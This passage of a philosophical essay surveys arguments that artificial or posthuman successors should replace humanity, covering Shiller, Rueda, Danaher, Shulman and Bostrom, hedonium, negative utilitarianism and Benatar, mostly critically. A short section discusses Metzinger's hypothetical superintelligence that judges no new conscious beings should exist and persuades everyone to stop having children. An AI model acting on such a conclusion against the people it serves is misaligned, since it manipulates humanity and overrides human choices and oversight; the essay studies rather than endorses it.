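Shiller writes that humanity should "engineer the extinction of the human race", but his proposal is less violent than it sounds. Artificial progeny could take the place of the next human generation, or humanity could gradually dwindle. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a generation of ten billion would shrink to about ten million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. Shiller doesn't justify forcing the change on living people, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide.

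Shiller's proposal would leave everyone free to have human children, and he suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say over what kind of children to have. He also leaves open whether humanity is obliged to replace itself, and says that we may do nothing wrong if we carry on. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". At one point he allows small human communities to remain for the sake of diversity, so his proposal need not mean complete extinction.

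These limits make the thesis more acceptable but its advice harder to carry out. The advice is for humanity as a whole, but individuals and couples decide whether to have children. A minority who wanted large families could keep the species going indefinitely, and nobody would be entitled to stop them.

Because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, the last generations would also have to live in reasonable comfort. Torres describes why they might not. People often console each other by saying that it's not the end of the world, which would be false at the end of humanity. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, even suggests that creating some extra people might be justifiable to make the last generation's lives less miserable. Shiller answers that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness,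 since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. That seems possible, but the company might do little to console someone who had wanted human grandchildren.

### Three objections and his replies

One objection is that a life without obstacles might be happy but shallow, and that human imperfections may give our lives depth. Shiller agrees that constraints can improve a life, but replies that this would count against replacement only if human lives were already close to ideal, or if designers were less able than nature to give successors the right imperfections. Evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and people don't behave as if it had. Parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate solvency later, for example. And if successors would benefit from dying, or from usually failing to find love,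 their designers could arrange it.

This is a good reply. A difficulty can be worth overcoming even if it is optional. Climbers, for example, value reaching a summit on foot even when a cable car runs to the top. This is a response to critics who might say that handicaps would mean less to successors who knew that a designer had chosen them and could remove them.

The next objection is that medicine and genetic engineering could perfect human beings, which would make replacement unnecessary. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch. Human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and complex interactions between genes and environment shape people's characters, so removing one fault might cause another. He also observed in 2017 that AI was advancing much faster than the treatment of our psychological faults. But faster progress towards capable machines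 may not bring faster progress towards machines with good lives. If improved humans could have lives nearly as good as the successors', replacement would no longer bring the great improvement that the Future Beneficence Principle requires.

His second reply doesn't depend on medical forecasts. Even perfect humans would have bodies of a certain size, which need food and space, and we have already turned much of the Earth's surface over to agriculture. *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin 2023) gives a reason to doubt that artificial beings would be easier to sustain. Their hardware would need rare metals that are difficult to extract and will eventually run out, whereas a sufficiently small human population could live on renewable resources. Conklin concludes that we ought not to create AI systems whose interests exceed our own, because they would endanger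 their own survival as well as ours. The evidence comes mainly from today's wasteful electronics, and later technology might improve on them. The Artificial Replacement Thesis applies only once artificial beings use resources more efficiently than humans do, so if Conklin is right, the time for replacement might never come.

According to the third objection, humans add to the diversity of the world, so we should preserve them for the same reasons as gorillas and blue whales. Shiller gives several replies:

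- Designers could create artificial beings who differed from each other far more than humans do.
- If natural diversity is what matters, humanity has already done it great damage, and a large artificial population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to nature.
- It may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied.
- A token human population would be enough to preserve whatever value there is in the existence of the species.

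Together these points are effective against someone who wants variety and doesn't mind where it comes from. But they conflict with each other, because if it is unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity, it is presumably also unfair to keep creating them in small communities. The promise to return land to nature also conflicts with a stronger thesis that Shiller considers about as plausible as his own. On that thesis, we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much, and give the resources to artificial beings. The comparison with whales doesn't address reasons other than diversity for wanting humanity to survive.

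### Where a sceptic can get off

Shiller allows readers to treat the paper as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits its premises by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Someone who is more confident that humanity should continue than that the Future Beneficence Principle is true can reasonably reject the principle. Like the woman with circular preferences about her will, people who accept all the premises and reject the conclusion have to give something up, but they can't decide what by consistency alone.

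He identifies three points at which a sceptic might reject the argument. One is to deny that people can create artificial minds, or that they could know they had done so. He considers this reasonable, particularly the doubt about knowledge, but warns that it doesn't answer the moral question. Someone who strongly opposes replacement and relies on this doubt alone would have to reconsider if scientists came to understand consciousness better.

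Another objection is that humans have a value that nothing can easily replace. The only such value Shiller can think of is naturalness, meaning being the product of undirected natural forces, and he considers it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. *Eigenism* (2026), which describes replacement as a temptation of utilitarian reasoning, proposes instead that individuals, human or artificial, matter most to a community when they contribute something irreplaceable. It warns against flooding the world with interchangeable digital minds, and compares the temptation to Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", in which a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. This objection is weaker against Shiller than against someone who wants as many minds as possible, because the successors he has in mind would have better lives than ours and could differ greatly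 from each other. It also doesn't favour humans as such, since an artificial being could be irreplaceable too.

The last way to reject the argument is to say that we owe very little to future generations, which Shiller calls an extreme view with few adherents. That may be true of the claim that we are free to ruin the climate if it suits us. But a person can accept strong duties to future people and still reject the argument for a similar reason, for example by holding that the duty is to secure decent lives rather than the best ones.

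The premise that replacement would require little sacrifice may be the most promising one to dispute, although Shiller doesn't list it as a place to disagree. He thinks of the sacrifice mostly as discomfort and loneliness. But if someone cares more about humanity continuing than about her own comfort, even a painless extinction would defeat one of her main aims. Shiller would answer that this attachment is understandable but has no weighty justification, and he compares it to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. The premise therefore depends on whether partiality to humanity is a mistake, a dispute the argument seemed at first to avoid.

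### Making way for posthumans

A parallel argument comes from the ethics of human reproduction. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, under which prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. It applies only to people who are going to have a child anyway. Shiller thinks this principle would support most of his argument, but he prefers his own because it includes the benefits to every later generation as well as the next. If replacement led to a lasting utopia, those benefits would keep accumulating.

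Rueda's *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022) applies procreative beneficence to the whole species. Here the successors would be biological descendants so changed by genetic enhancement that they could no longer have children with humans. Most people want humanity to have descendants of some kind, so humanity meets the condition in Savulescu's principle. If posthumans would have the best lives, humanity as a whole would then have a duty to aim for posthuman descendants. A strict utilitarian might go further and say that humanity should hasten its own extinction for their sake.

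A utilitarian who cares only about satisfying the preferences of existing beings would object that beings who don't exist have no interests to serve. Rueda replies that the argument works better on R. M. Hare's account of classical utilitarianism, which counts the interest that possible happy beings have in coming into existence. Shiller's principle doesn't depend on this disputed idea, because it is based on levels of well-being in different futures, not on what possible beings want.

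Rueda sets out the case for a duty of self-extinction in order to reject it on three grounds. First, many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with new hierarchies or even war between them. Second, the project would be unfair to the generations and laboratory animals that bore its burdens. It would also take money from work on problems such as poverty and climate change, and an asteroid or a nuclear war might end everything before any posthumans existed. Third, posthumans might not value what we had designed them to enjoy, since we may be no better at imagining what is good for them than chimpanzees are at imagining what is good for us.

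Shiller's version avoids some of these problems. His thesis applies only once people can design artificial beings with much better lives, so it doesn't require several generations to make sacrifices for a species that might never appear. It also doesn't require altering the human population's genes. The difficulty about values is smaller too if designers can choose what their successors care about, although successors much wiser than their designers might revise those choices. People who refuse to make way are still a problem. Because Shiller rules out force, the two populations might have to share the Earth for a very long time, and any conflict between them would reduce the benefits.

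Rueda also suggests that posthumans might become dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction in favour of something better still. The same could happen to artificial successors, perhaps soon after they replaced humans, since a principle requiring humans to make way for better beings would apply to those beings too. A defender of the principle could accept this, because each change would be an improvement and the series would stop if some beings reached the best possible life.

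These objections are mostly about the transition. Rueda says creating posthumans may seem good in principle and still go wrong in practice. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that a world of flourishing posthumans would be better than ours if it could come about without any harm or loss.

### Artificial offspring without human extinction

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that we have reason to create artificial successors because doing so would make our own lives more meaningful. His artificial offspring would think and value much as humans do but would be less fragile, like the android Data in *Star Trek*. He says that what happens to them matters too, but his argument concerns the benefit to us.

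The argument builds on two of Scheffler's thought experiments. In one, you live a full life but know that a disaster such as an asteroid strike will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. In the other, everyone has become infertile, so no new people are born. Scheffler expects most of us to feel despair in both cases. A scientist, for example, might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that nobody will live to need. Nobody dies early in the infertility case, so our despair there suggests that we care about the continued existence of people we will never know. Scheffler concludes that the meaning of our lives depends partly on a "collective afterlife", his term for the lives of others after our deaths.

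Danaher changes this idea in two ways. He says the later beings need only be human-like, with similar projects and values, and that a collective afterlife is better if it is less likely to end. He argues that we have reason to pursue projects that make a good collective afterlife more likely. Artificial offspring would probably last longer than biological ones, since they could survive long voyages in space without food, water or oxygen. They might also be better at continuing our scientific, moral and artistic work. He therefore concludes that we have reason to create them, though other considerations might outweigh it.

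Danaher adds that artificial offspring would have some ethical advantages. Women bear most of the burden of human reproduction, and nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create an artificial child. Artificial offspring could also avoid genetic disorders and perhaps pain, if another warning system alerted them to damage. This would answer some of Benatar's complaints about human life, though Danaher thinks only that those complaints might be right and are worth hedging against.

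The step from humans to human-like beings is the most doubtful. In the infertility case, humanity and everything human-like disappear together, so we can't tell from our despair which loss we mind. Danaher also asks us to imagine that the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings who share our outlook, and that a disaster will destroy them thirty days after we die. He expects us to feel a similar despair. Perhaps we would, but this shows only that such successors would be much better than nothing, not that we would be as content with them as with human descendants.

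If Danaher is right about the test, he has also given Shiller some help, because the last humans would suffer less from being replaced if they could see artificial beings carrying on their work. But Danaher says it is very important that these artificial offspring are not drastically different from us, since they might otherwise stop caring about our projects. Shiller wants successors with the best possible lives, and he welcomes a great variety of forms. The more these successors differed from humans, the less they could do to give the last humans' lives meaning.

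Danaher's argument doesn't require humans to be replaced either. He says explicitly that he isn't calling for an end to biological reproduction and that humans and artificial offspring could continue together. His premises give a reason to keep both. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving some long period, artificial offspring have a 90 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one survives is then 98 per cent, and replacing humans would lower it to 90 per cent. The calculation would change if the offspring were dangerous to humans, and he gives that danger as one reason to proceed carefully.

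Other philosophers would create successors only as a last resort. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) defends a proposal he made earlier with Andrea Lavazza. They argued that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, creating silicon-based successors that preserved some of humanity's value would be better than doing nothing. Torres had associated their work with "digital eugenics", but Vilaça replies that they advocate neither extinction nor replacement. Someone who prefers a human future to any other could consistently accept their proposal, because it applies only when a human future is no longer possible.

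## Goals that count only happiness or suffering

Shiller tried to argue for replacement without relying on a complete theory of value. Someone whose only goal is to maximize total pleasure minus suffering needs much less argument to reach the same conclusion. She values human beings only for what they feel, so if the same resources would produce more pleasure in beings of another kind, she prefers those beings.

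Humans are unlikely to be the most efficient source of pleasure. Much of the cortex handles detailed vision, for example, yet blind people are just as conscious as anyone else. A designer who wanted only pleasure could leave such parts out. The ideal result is called hedonium, which Häggström defines as the configuration of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Nobody knows what hedonium would be like. It may not contain anyone we would recognise as a person, but that wouldn't matter to a strict maximiser of pleasure.

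### Beings that need less to live well

In 1974 Robert Nozick, a critic of utilitarianism, imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population could have a similar effect. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that engineers might one day build utility monsters, assuming that suitably designed machines can be conscious. It replaces Nozick's insulting term with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

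Shulman and Bostrom describe ways that digital minds could need fewer resources or live faster than humans. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind in moments, and the copy would not need a house, a doctor or clean air. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think faster, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. With enough hardware, a mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much a longer life benefits someone.

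Designers could also improve the experiences themselves. People enjoy food only while they are hungry, boredom dulls any pleasure they repeat, and only a few can enjoy high status. Designers could remove these limits, and might even create pleasures more intense than any that humans can feel. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. There was therefore more selection pressure for terrible pains than for equally strong pleasures, and designers could correct the imbalance. This evolutionary argument is more speculative than the point about easily made copies, since it relies on a guess about why pains feel as strong as they do.

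The argument also works if well-being consists in getting what one wants rather than in pleasure. Designers could create minds that want only something easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. On this theory, a universe full of such minds, all satisfied, would be better than ours. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory, and some philosophers count only reasonable desires towards well-being. But digital minds could presumably also have desires for friendship and knowledge that are easy to satisfy.

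*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom's use of "super-beneficiary" is ambiguous. They define it as an individual who gets more well-being from resources than a human can, but they also count rapid copying as a way to create super-beneficiaries. A million copies of an ordinary mind might together outweigh a human even if no single copy does. Someone who wants to maximise total pleasure can ignore this distinction, but it matters to someone who thinks the size of each individual's claim is important and would save one person's life before curing a million headaches.

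A maximiser also has no reason to expect the best minds to be about the size of ours. If larger minds need more resources but their well-being grows more slowly than those resources, she should want vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, she should want a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

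### What it costs to keep humans

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has R units of resources, and each unit can support either one human life worth 1 or successors whose lives are worth 200 altogether. If the successors get everything, total well-being is 200R. If humans keep a share f of the resources, they produce fR and the successors produce 200(1 − f)R, for a total of 200R − 199fR. Keeping humans therefore lowers total well-being by 199fR. With R at 10 billion, the losses are as follows.

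| Share kept for humans | Number of humans | Cost in units of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 billion | 1,990 billion |
| 1/2 | 5 billion | 995 billion |
| 1/10,000 | 1 million | 199 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.99 million |

The loss of well-being from keeping humans shrinks as their number falls, but doesn't reach zero until there are none left. So for someone who cares only about the total, the best number of humans is zero. This holds however small the successors' advantage is. If they were only one per cent better than humans at producing well-being, the loss would be 0.01fR, and she would still prefer a world without us.

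She would keep humans only if their continuation had a value K, separate from well-being, that was greater than 199fR. For someone whose goals include only well-being, K must be zero.

Ben, who gave human well-being five times the weight of the successors', preferred the human world when the successors' total was four times as large. Here he would favour the successors, because he would value each unit of resources at 5 if humans used it and 200 if the successors did. Earlier he could also protect the human world by adding a value, K, of 180 billion for the survival of humanity as such. That is now too little to justify giving humans even half the resources, which would reduce total well-being by 995 billion, but it is more than enough to justify keeping a million people. If K depends only on whether humanity survives, Ben should choose the smallest population that counts as survival, because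 each additional human reduces total well-being by 199 units and adds nothing to K. He would then prevent extinction but still accept the replacement of all but a token human population. To want billions of humans, he would have to give each human life an extra value of more than 199.

### When extra resources bring smaller gains

The calculation assumes that the last unit of resources is as useful to the successors as the first. But the successors might use the best materials and sites first, so that their gain from each further unit falls in a straight line from 200 to zero as their share rises to 100 per cent. If humans still gain 1 from any unit, the successors' gain from another unit drops below 1 once they have 99.5 per cent of the resources. A maximiser would then leave the remaining 50 million units to 50 million humans.

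This protection is fragile because it works only if humans can make good use of resources that successors can't, such as farmland of no value to machines. A designer who noticed 50 million unused units would probably try to invent a successor that could use them, perhaps one that lived on grass. If she succeeded, the maximiser would no longer have any reason to keep the humans.

Diminishing returns for each individual don't remove the case for replacement. A rich person gets less from an extra meal than a poor person does, but once the existing successors have enough, a maximiser can use the next unit of resources to create more of them. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, faces the same difficulty. Suppose that a life contributes the square root of its well-being to the value of an outcome. A human life worth 1 still contributes 1.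 If one unit of resources supports ten successors at 20 each, each contributes about 4.5, for a total of about 45. The successors' advantage falls from a factor of 200 to about 45, but replacement still produces far more value.

The result changes more if additional well-being counts for less as a group's total grows. Suppose the value of an outcome is the square root of total human well-being plus the square root of the successors' total. The best division then gives humans one unit in every 201, enough for almost 50 million people. If logarithms replace the square roots, the best division is half and half, however efficient the successors are. Someone who accepts such a view can value only well-being and still want a large human population.

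But she must explain why the groups that matter are humans and successors rather than, say, people with different eye colours. She must also say what happens when someone creates a new kind of successor, since dividing the same well-being among more groups would seem to improve the world by itself. If she answers that the human group matters because it is ours, she is being partial to humanity again. A better answer might be that some groups have much worse lives than others because of what they are, and that fairness requires special concern for them. This reason is impartial, but it protects humans only as long as they are worse off.

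### A galaxy for humanity

Bostrom considered a compromise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Häggström quotes and calls astonishing. If maximising pleasure were the whole of morality, but people could still choose what a superintelligent machine would do, they would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom suggests turning almost the entire accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium and keeping a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years.

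Shulman and Bostrom make a similar proposal for digital minds. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, the last policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. They think that from an ordinary human perspective it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving everything to humans. Their reason is that digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be far more than humanity has now.

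A strict maximiser would still reject both compromises. She compares totals, and 99.99 per cent of a total is less than all of it. In the example with 10 billion units, giving humans a share of 1/10,000 reduces total well-being by 199 million units. To her, that is as great a loss as the absence of 199 million good human lives. Giving up the Milky Way would be a far greater loss, and the pleasure missing from it would matter just as much to her even though a hundred billion other galaxies were already full of pleasure.

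She might accept a reserve as a means, if it prevented a war or if humans were useful to the successors. Shulman and Bostrom defend their proposal partly on such grounds, along with moral doubt and respect for different moral views. But none of these reasons would make a world with the reserve better, by her standard, than the same world without it. Someone who finds Bostrom's offer obviously generous and thinks only a fanatic would refuse it probably values something besides pleasure.

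### Higher pleasures and other ways of adding up

Some people who count only well-being would object to hedonium because they think pleasures differ in kind. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a version of the total view in which each life gets two scores, one for something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures" and one for lower pleasures. The world with the higher total of higher-pleasure scores is better, and lower pleasures matter only if those totals tie. If hedonium contains nothing but simple bliss, its higher-pleasure score is zero, so a single human who understood a theorem or loved a poem would outweigh any number of galaxies full of hedonium.

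This is an effective defence against hedonium, but not against every successor. Digital minds might have more of the higher pleasures than humans do, if they could pursue harder projects or sustain deeper friendships.

Other views don't simply add up everyone's well-being. On the average view, the better outcome is the one with the higher average. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the outcome only if its well-being is above some positive level, and a life below that level makes things worse even if it is worth living. Whether these views favour replacement depends on how the successors' well-being is spread among them. In the table below, one unit of resources supports either one human or one of three successor populations, each with a total well-being of 200. The critical level is 0.5, and the last column adds up how far each life is above or below it.

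| What one unit supports | Total | Average | Sum relative to critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 successors at 20 each | 200 | 20 | 195 |
| 200 successors at 1 each | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 2,000 successors at 0.1 each | 200 | 0.1 | −800 |

Ten excellent successors are better than one human on all three views. Two hundred successors with lives like ours are only as good as the human on the average view, because adding equally good lives doesn't change the average. The 2,000 barely happy minds are better than the human on the total view but worse on the average and critical-level views. With a critical level of 0.5, a world of such minds would be worse than an empty one.

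The last case might be realistic. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of "ems", minds copied from scanned human brains, where copies that exist for only a few minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen thinks that such lives would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If so, Hanson's future would be a moral catastrophe on the critical-level view, although someone who holds the total view might welcome it.

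The average view also protects humans less than it seems to, because the average includes every being that has ever lived. Most of them were wild animals, and Mogensen finds some reason to fear that their lives were bad on average. When the existing population is very large, the amount by which a new life improves the average depends on how far that life exceeds the existing average. If that average is −1, the human in the table exceeds it by 2, the ten excellent successors by 210 in total, and the 2,000 barely happy minds by 2,200 in total. The barely happy minds, which looked worst on the average view, are now the best option. The case for replacing humanity then depends on how happy past animals were, which few people would expect and many philosophers consider a serious fault of the view.

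A strict person-affecting view gives nobody a reason to create successors, however efficient they are, and it forbids creating them if they would harm people who already exist. But it protects only people alive now, not humanity's future.

The ranking can also change once successors exist, because they can then gain or lose like anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian calculation, all resources should then go to them even if humanity perishes. A person could therefore have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries but, if someone else created them, a duty to give them everything. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against creating posthumans because their claims might override ours.

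Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject a strict person-affecting view, because it gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. They mention a weaker version, which gives extra weight to existing people but also counts the value of new lives. This could justify providing generously for everyone alive today, but it is harder to see how it would justify a large human population in a thousand years, when none of today's people would be there to benefit.

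### When suffering matters most

Digital minds could be copied, run fast and feel intensely, which would multiply pain as readily as pleasure. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness may therefore prefer having no successors to having better ones. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include safeguards against such suffering.

Negative utilitarianism, the purest form of this position, holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total suffering. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, though he later rejected the utilitarian reading of his remarks. The next table compares four worlds, again using invented figures in billions of units, and leaves out animals for now.

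| World | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Very happy successors | 205 | 5 | 200 |
| Successors who never suffer | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian prefers the very happy successors and ranks the empty world last. A negative utilitarian considers the empty world and the painless successors equally good, and the human world the worst of the four. Mogensen notes that a negative utilitarian could use happiness to break ties without departing from Popper's remarks. The painless successors would then rank first, and the negative utilitarian would favour replacement. But this requires certainty that the successors would never suffer, because even a small chance of pain would make the empty world better.

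Many people, including Torres, hold the milder view that happiness counts but suffering counts more. Suppose each unit of suffering weighs w times as much as a unit of happiness. The human world in the table is then worse than nothing if w is above 6, and the world of very happy successors is worse than nothing if w is above 41. A person whose w is 20 would therefore prefer an empty world to ours, but either kind of successor to an empty world.

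### Smart's objection and the suffering that would remain

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart raised the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian would have to consider an instant, painless end to the whole human race better than letting people live. Smart took this as proof that the theory is wrong.

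Mogensen replies that the argument is not quite valid because it leaves out animals. The end of humanity would end human suffering, but wild animals would still starve, fall ill and get eaten. Smart should have said that a negative utilitarian must prefer the end of all beings that can suffer. This correction makes the theory no more attractive, but it means that negative utilitarians need not want humanity alone to disappear.

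People who care only about reducing suffering might even want humanity to survive, because humans may be the only beings on Earth who can deliberately reduce the suffering of others. If humans suffer 10 billion units and wild animals suffer 100 billion, human extinction would leave 100 billion. If humans stayed and eventually found ways to relieve more than a tenth of the animals' suffering, the total would be lower than without them. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, wanted civilisation to continue for a related reason. He hoped that all life everywhere would end, but thought people knew far too little to see how that might happen, so they should keep working and learning.

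Humanity's record so far gives this argument mixed support. American farms alone produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people believe these birds' lives are not worth living, although the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk disagree. But land-dwelling vertebrates have declined by about 28 per cent over forty years, and if most wild animals have bad lives, a negative utilitarian should regard that decline as an improvement. People might also save life on Earth from the brightening Sun, which would otherwise destroy it in about a billion years, and so prolong whatever suffering it contains.

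The argument also favours capable successors as much as it favours humans. A negative utilitarian who wants someone to look after the animals should choose whoever would do it best while suffering least, and that may not be us. The argument is therefore a stronger reply to those who prefer an empty world than to those who prefer replacement.

Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group sympathetic to such views, mentions some exceptions in its *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. For example, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist count themselves as members of the "negative utilitarian family", and Clark Wolf defends a similar principle for decisions about population. Others revise the theory to avoid Smart's conclusion. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) replaces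 the aim of minimising suffering with a theory of value based on needs. Such a revision can help if people need things other than freedom from pain, because ending their lives would then frustrate those needs as well as prevent suffering.

### Bad lives, good lives and Benatar's asymmetry

A more popular view is the procreation asymmetry, according to which adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, because if people go on having children, some of the children will be miserable, and the happiness of the rest won't compensate for that.

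Mogensen argues that this reasoning wrongly assumes that a bad change combined with a neutral one must be bad overall. The counterexample involves three worlds. In the first, a woman lives alone with a life worth 5. In the second, her life is the same, but there is also a man whose life is worth 1. In the third, both have lives worth 4. The second world is not worse than the first, since adding a happy life is neutral. The third is better than the second, since the same two people have more well-being in total and share it equally. So the third can't be worse than the first. Yet between the first world and the third, the woman loses one unit, which is bad, and the only other change is the addition of a happy man, which is supposed to be neutral. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry must therefore accept that adding happy lives can sometimes cancel out a loss.

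Added happy lives can also cancel out a gain. If a woman's life rises from 5 to 6 and a man appears with a life worth 1, the result can't be better than a world where she exists alone at 5. If it were, a world in which both had lives worth 5 would be better still, but that world only adds a happy man to the first one, which the asymmetry doesn't count as an improvement. Mogensen therefore doubts that a believer in the asymmetry can easily show that human survival would be better than extinction, even if every future life is good. The same doubt would apply to any case for successors. The asymmetry seems to leave a person unable to rank many of these worlds.

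David Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within each life. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists to miss it. A person who never exists therefore avoids all the pains of life, which is good, and loses nothing by missing its pleasures. Since every life includes some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. He says it would be better if there were no more people and no more conscious life, which rules out almost any successor. But Torres explains that Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction".

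Mogensen's reply uses one of Benatar's own concessions. Benatar says that a life with mild pleasure and no pain at all would be neither better nor worse than never existing. Such a life might have two periods, each worth 1. Another life might have great happiness worth 5 in the first period and slight suffering worth −1 in the second. The second life seems clearly better for the person who lives it. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, because the first life isn't. Benatar could avoid this conclusion only by denying that it is ever worth accepting some pain for greater happiness at another time, which would make it a mistake to train for a race or go to the dentist before a holiday.

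Even if Benatar were right, his concession would permit creating successors who never felt any pain. Creating them would be neither better nor worse than not creating them, as it is for a negative utilitarian who doesn't use happiness to break ties.

Pro-extinctionists also disagree about whether an empty world would be good or only better than the alternatives. According to Torres, Benatar apparently thinks it would be good, while the Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson calls it the best possible world but says he would not call it good. This disagreement doesn't affect a choice between worlds, since both rank the empty one higher.

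### A benevolent machine that prefers no one

In a 2017 thought experiment called "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a well-meaning superintelligent machine that reasons this way and concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence. Torres describes a similar scenario, in which a superintelligence convinces everyone that Benatar is right. People stop having children, and the species dies out over about 120 years.

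In most stories about dangerous machines, the machine has a worthless goal, like making paperclips. This machine's goal is to reduce suffering, which many people would want it to do. Anyone who dislikes its conclusion therefore has to find a mistake in its reasoning or add something to its goals.

A supporter of the machine could call our dislike a bias, because evolution would have given our ancestors a strong desire to survive and have children whether or not their lives were pleasant. But this argument has the same weakness as the evolutionary case against partiality to humanity. It would count equally against our concern about pain, on which the machine's main goal is based.

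The machine's intelligence doesn't show that it is right either, if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct. A sufficiently intelligent machine that relied on Benatar's asymmetry might notice the flaw that Mogensen points out.

### Whether traditional utilitarians can use Smart's objection

Traditional utilitarians often cite Smart's objection as a reason to prefer their own theory. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, thinks this is a mistake because their theory faces a similar objection. They have to favour killing everyone if the replacements would have enough extra well-being. Prioritarians have the same problem, since they too think a large enough gain for new beings can outweigh the loss of the old ones. Knutsson argues that the two objections are about equally strong, so anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of Smart's objection but accepts the traditional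 theory must explain why replacement is much less of a problem. He does not claim that either objection succeeds.

One explanation is that replacement leaves flourishing beings behind, while killing everyone without replacing them leaves nothing. The victims lose everything either way. The difference matters to people who already think new happy lives have value, but it won't persuade those who doubt this. It would also be little comfort to the victims, who might reasonably ask why they should care what took their place.

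A related reply is that negative utilitarianism conflicts with more of what people care about than traditional utilitarianism does. A negative utilitarian gives no positive weight to any part of a person's life, however much that person enjoys it and wants it to continue. A traditional utilitarian counts that enjoyment and would give it up only for a greater amount elsewhere. Negative utilitarianism would have this further conflict even in a world where nobody could create better beings. This seems to me the strongest reason to think that the two objections differ, but it shows only that negative utilitarianism has an additional fault.

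Traditional utilitarians can also say that killing people would have terrible consequences in practice, or that nobody could be sure enough of the successors' happiness to justify it. These are sensible replies, but negative utilitarians can give them too. An attempt to end all suffering might fail and leave the survivors in agony, and a movement known to want everyone dead would have trouble persuading people to reduce suffering in other ways. These points explain why neither theory justifies violence in ordinary circumstances, but they don't change which resulting world is better under either theory.

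Some utilitarians accept the implication and say that a world of much happier beings would be better, even if they don't welcome the thought. Their position is consistent, but a negative utilitarian can accept Smart's conclusion just as consistently. Other people reject both theories because they think it is wrong to kill people for the sake of a better total. Knutsson's comparison gives them no reason to reconsider, although it doesn't settle which world they should prefer if humanity ended without any killing.

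Traditional and negative utilitarians can also agree in preferring an empty world. In the earlier table, traditional utilitarians preferred the human world to an empty one because its happiness was 60 and its suffering was 10. If its suffering had been 70, they would have preferred the empty world, as negative utilitarians do. Parfit hoped that our descendants would make the future very good, but he wrote only that they "might" do so.

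## What a successor would need in order to be better

Most people want the future to contain friendship, knowledge, freedom, variety and achievements that are real as well as pleasant, in addition to a large surplus of happiness over suffering. They therefore can't compare humans with successors by pleasure alone. They also have to ask which of these other things the successors would have, and how much a missing one would matter.

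### A future with one part missing

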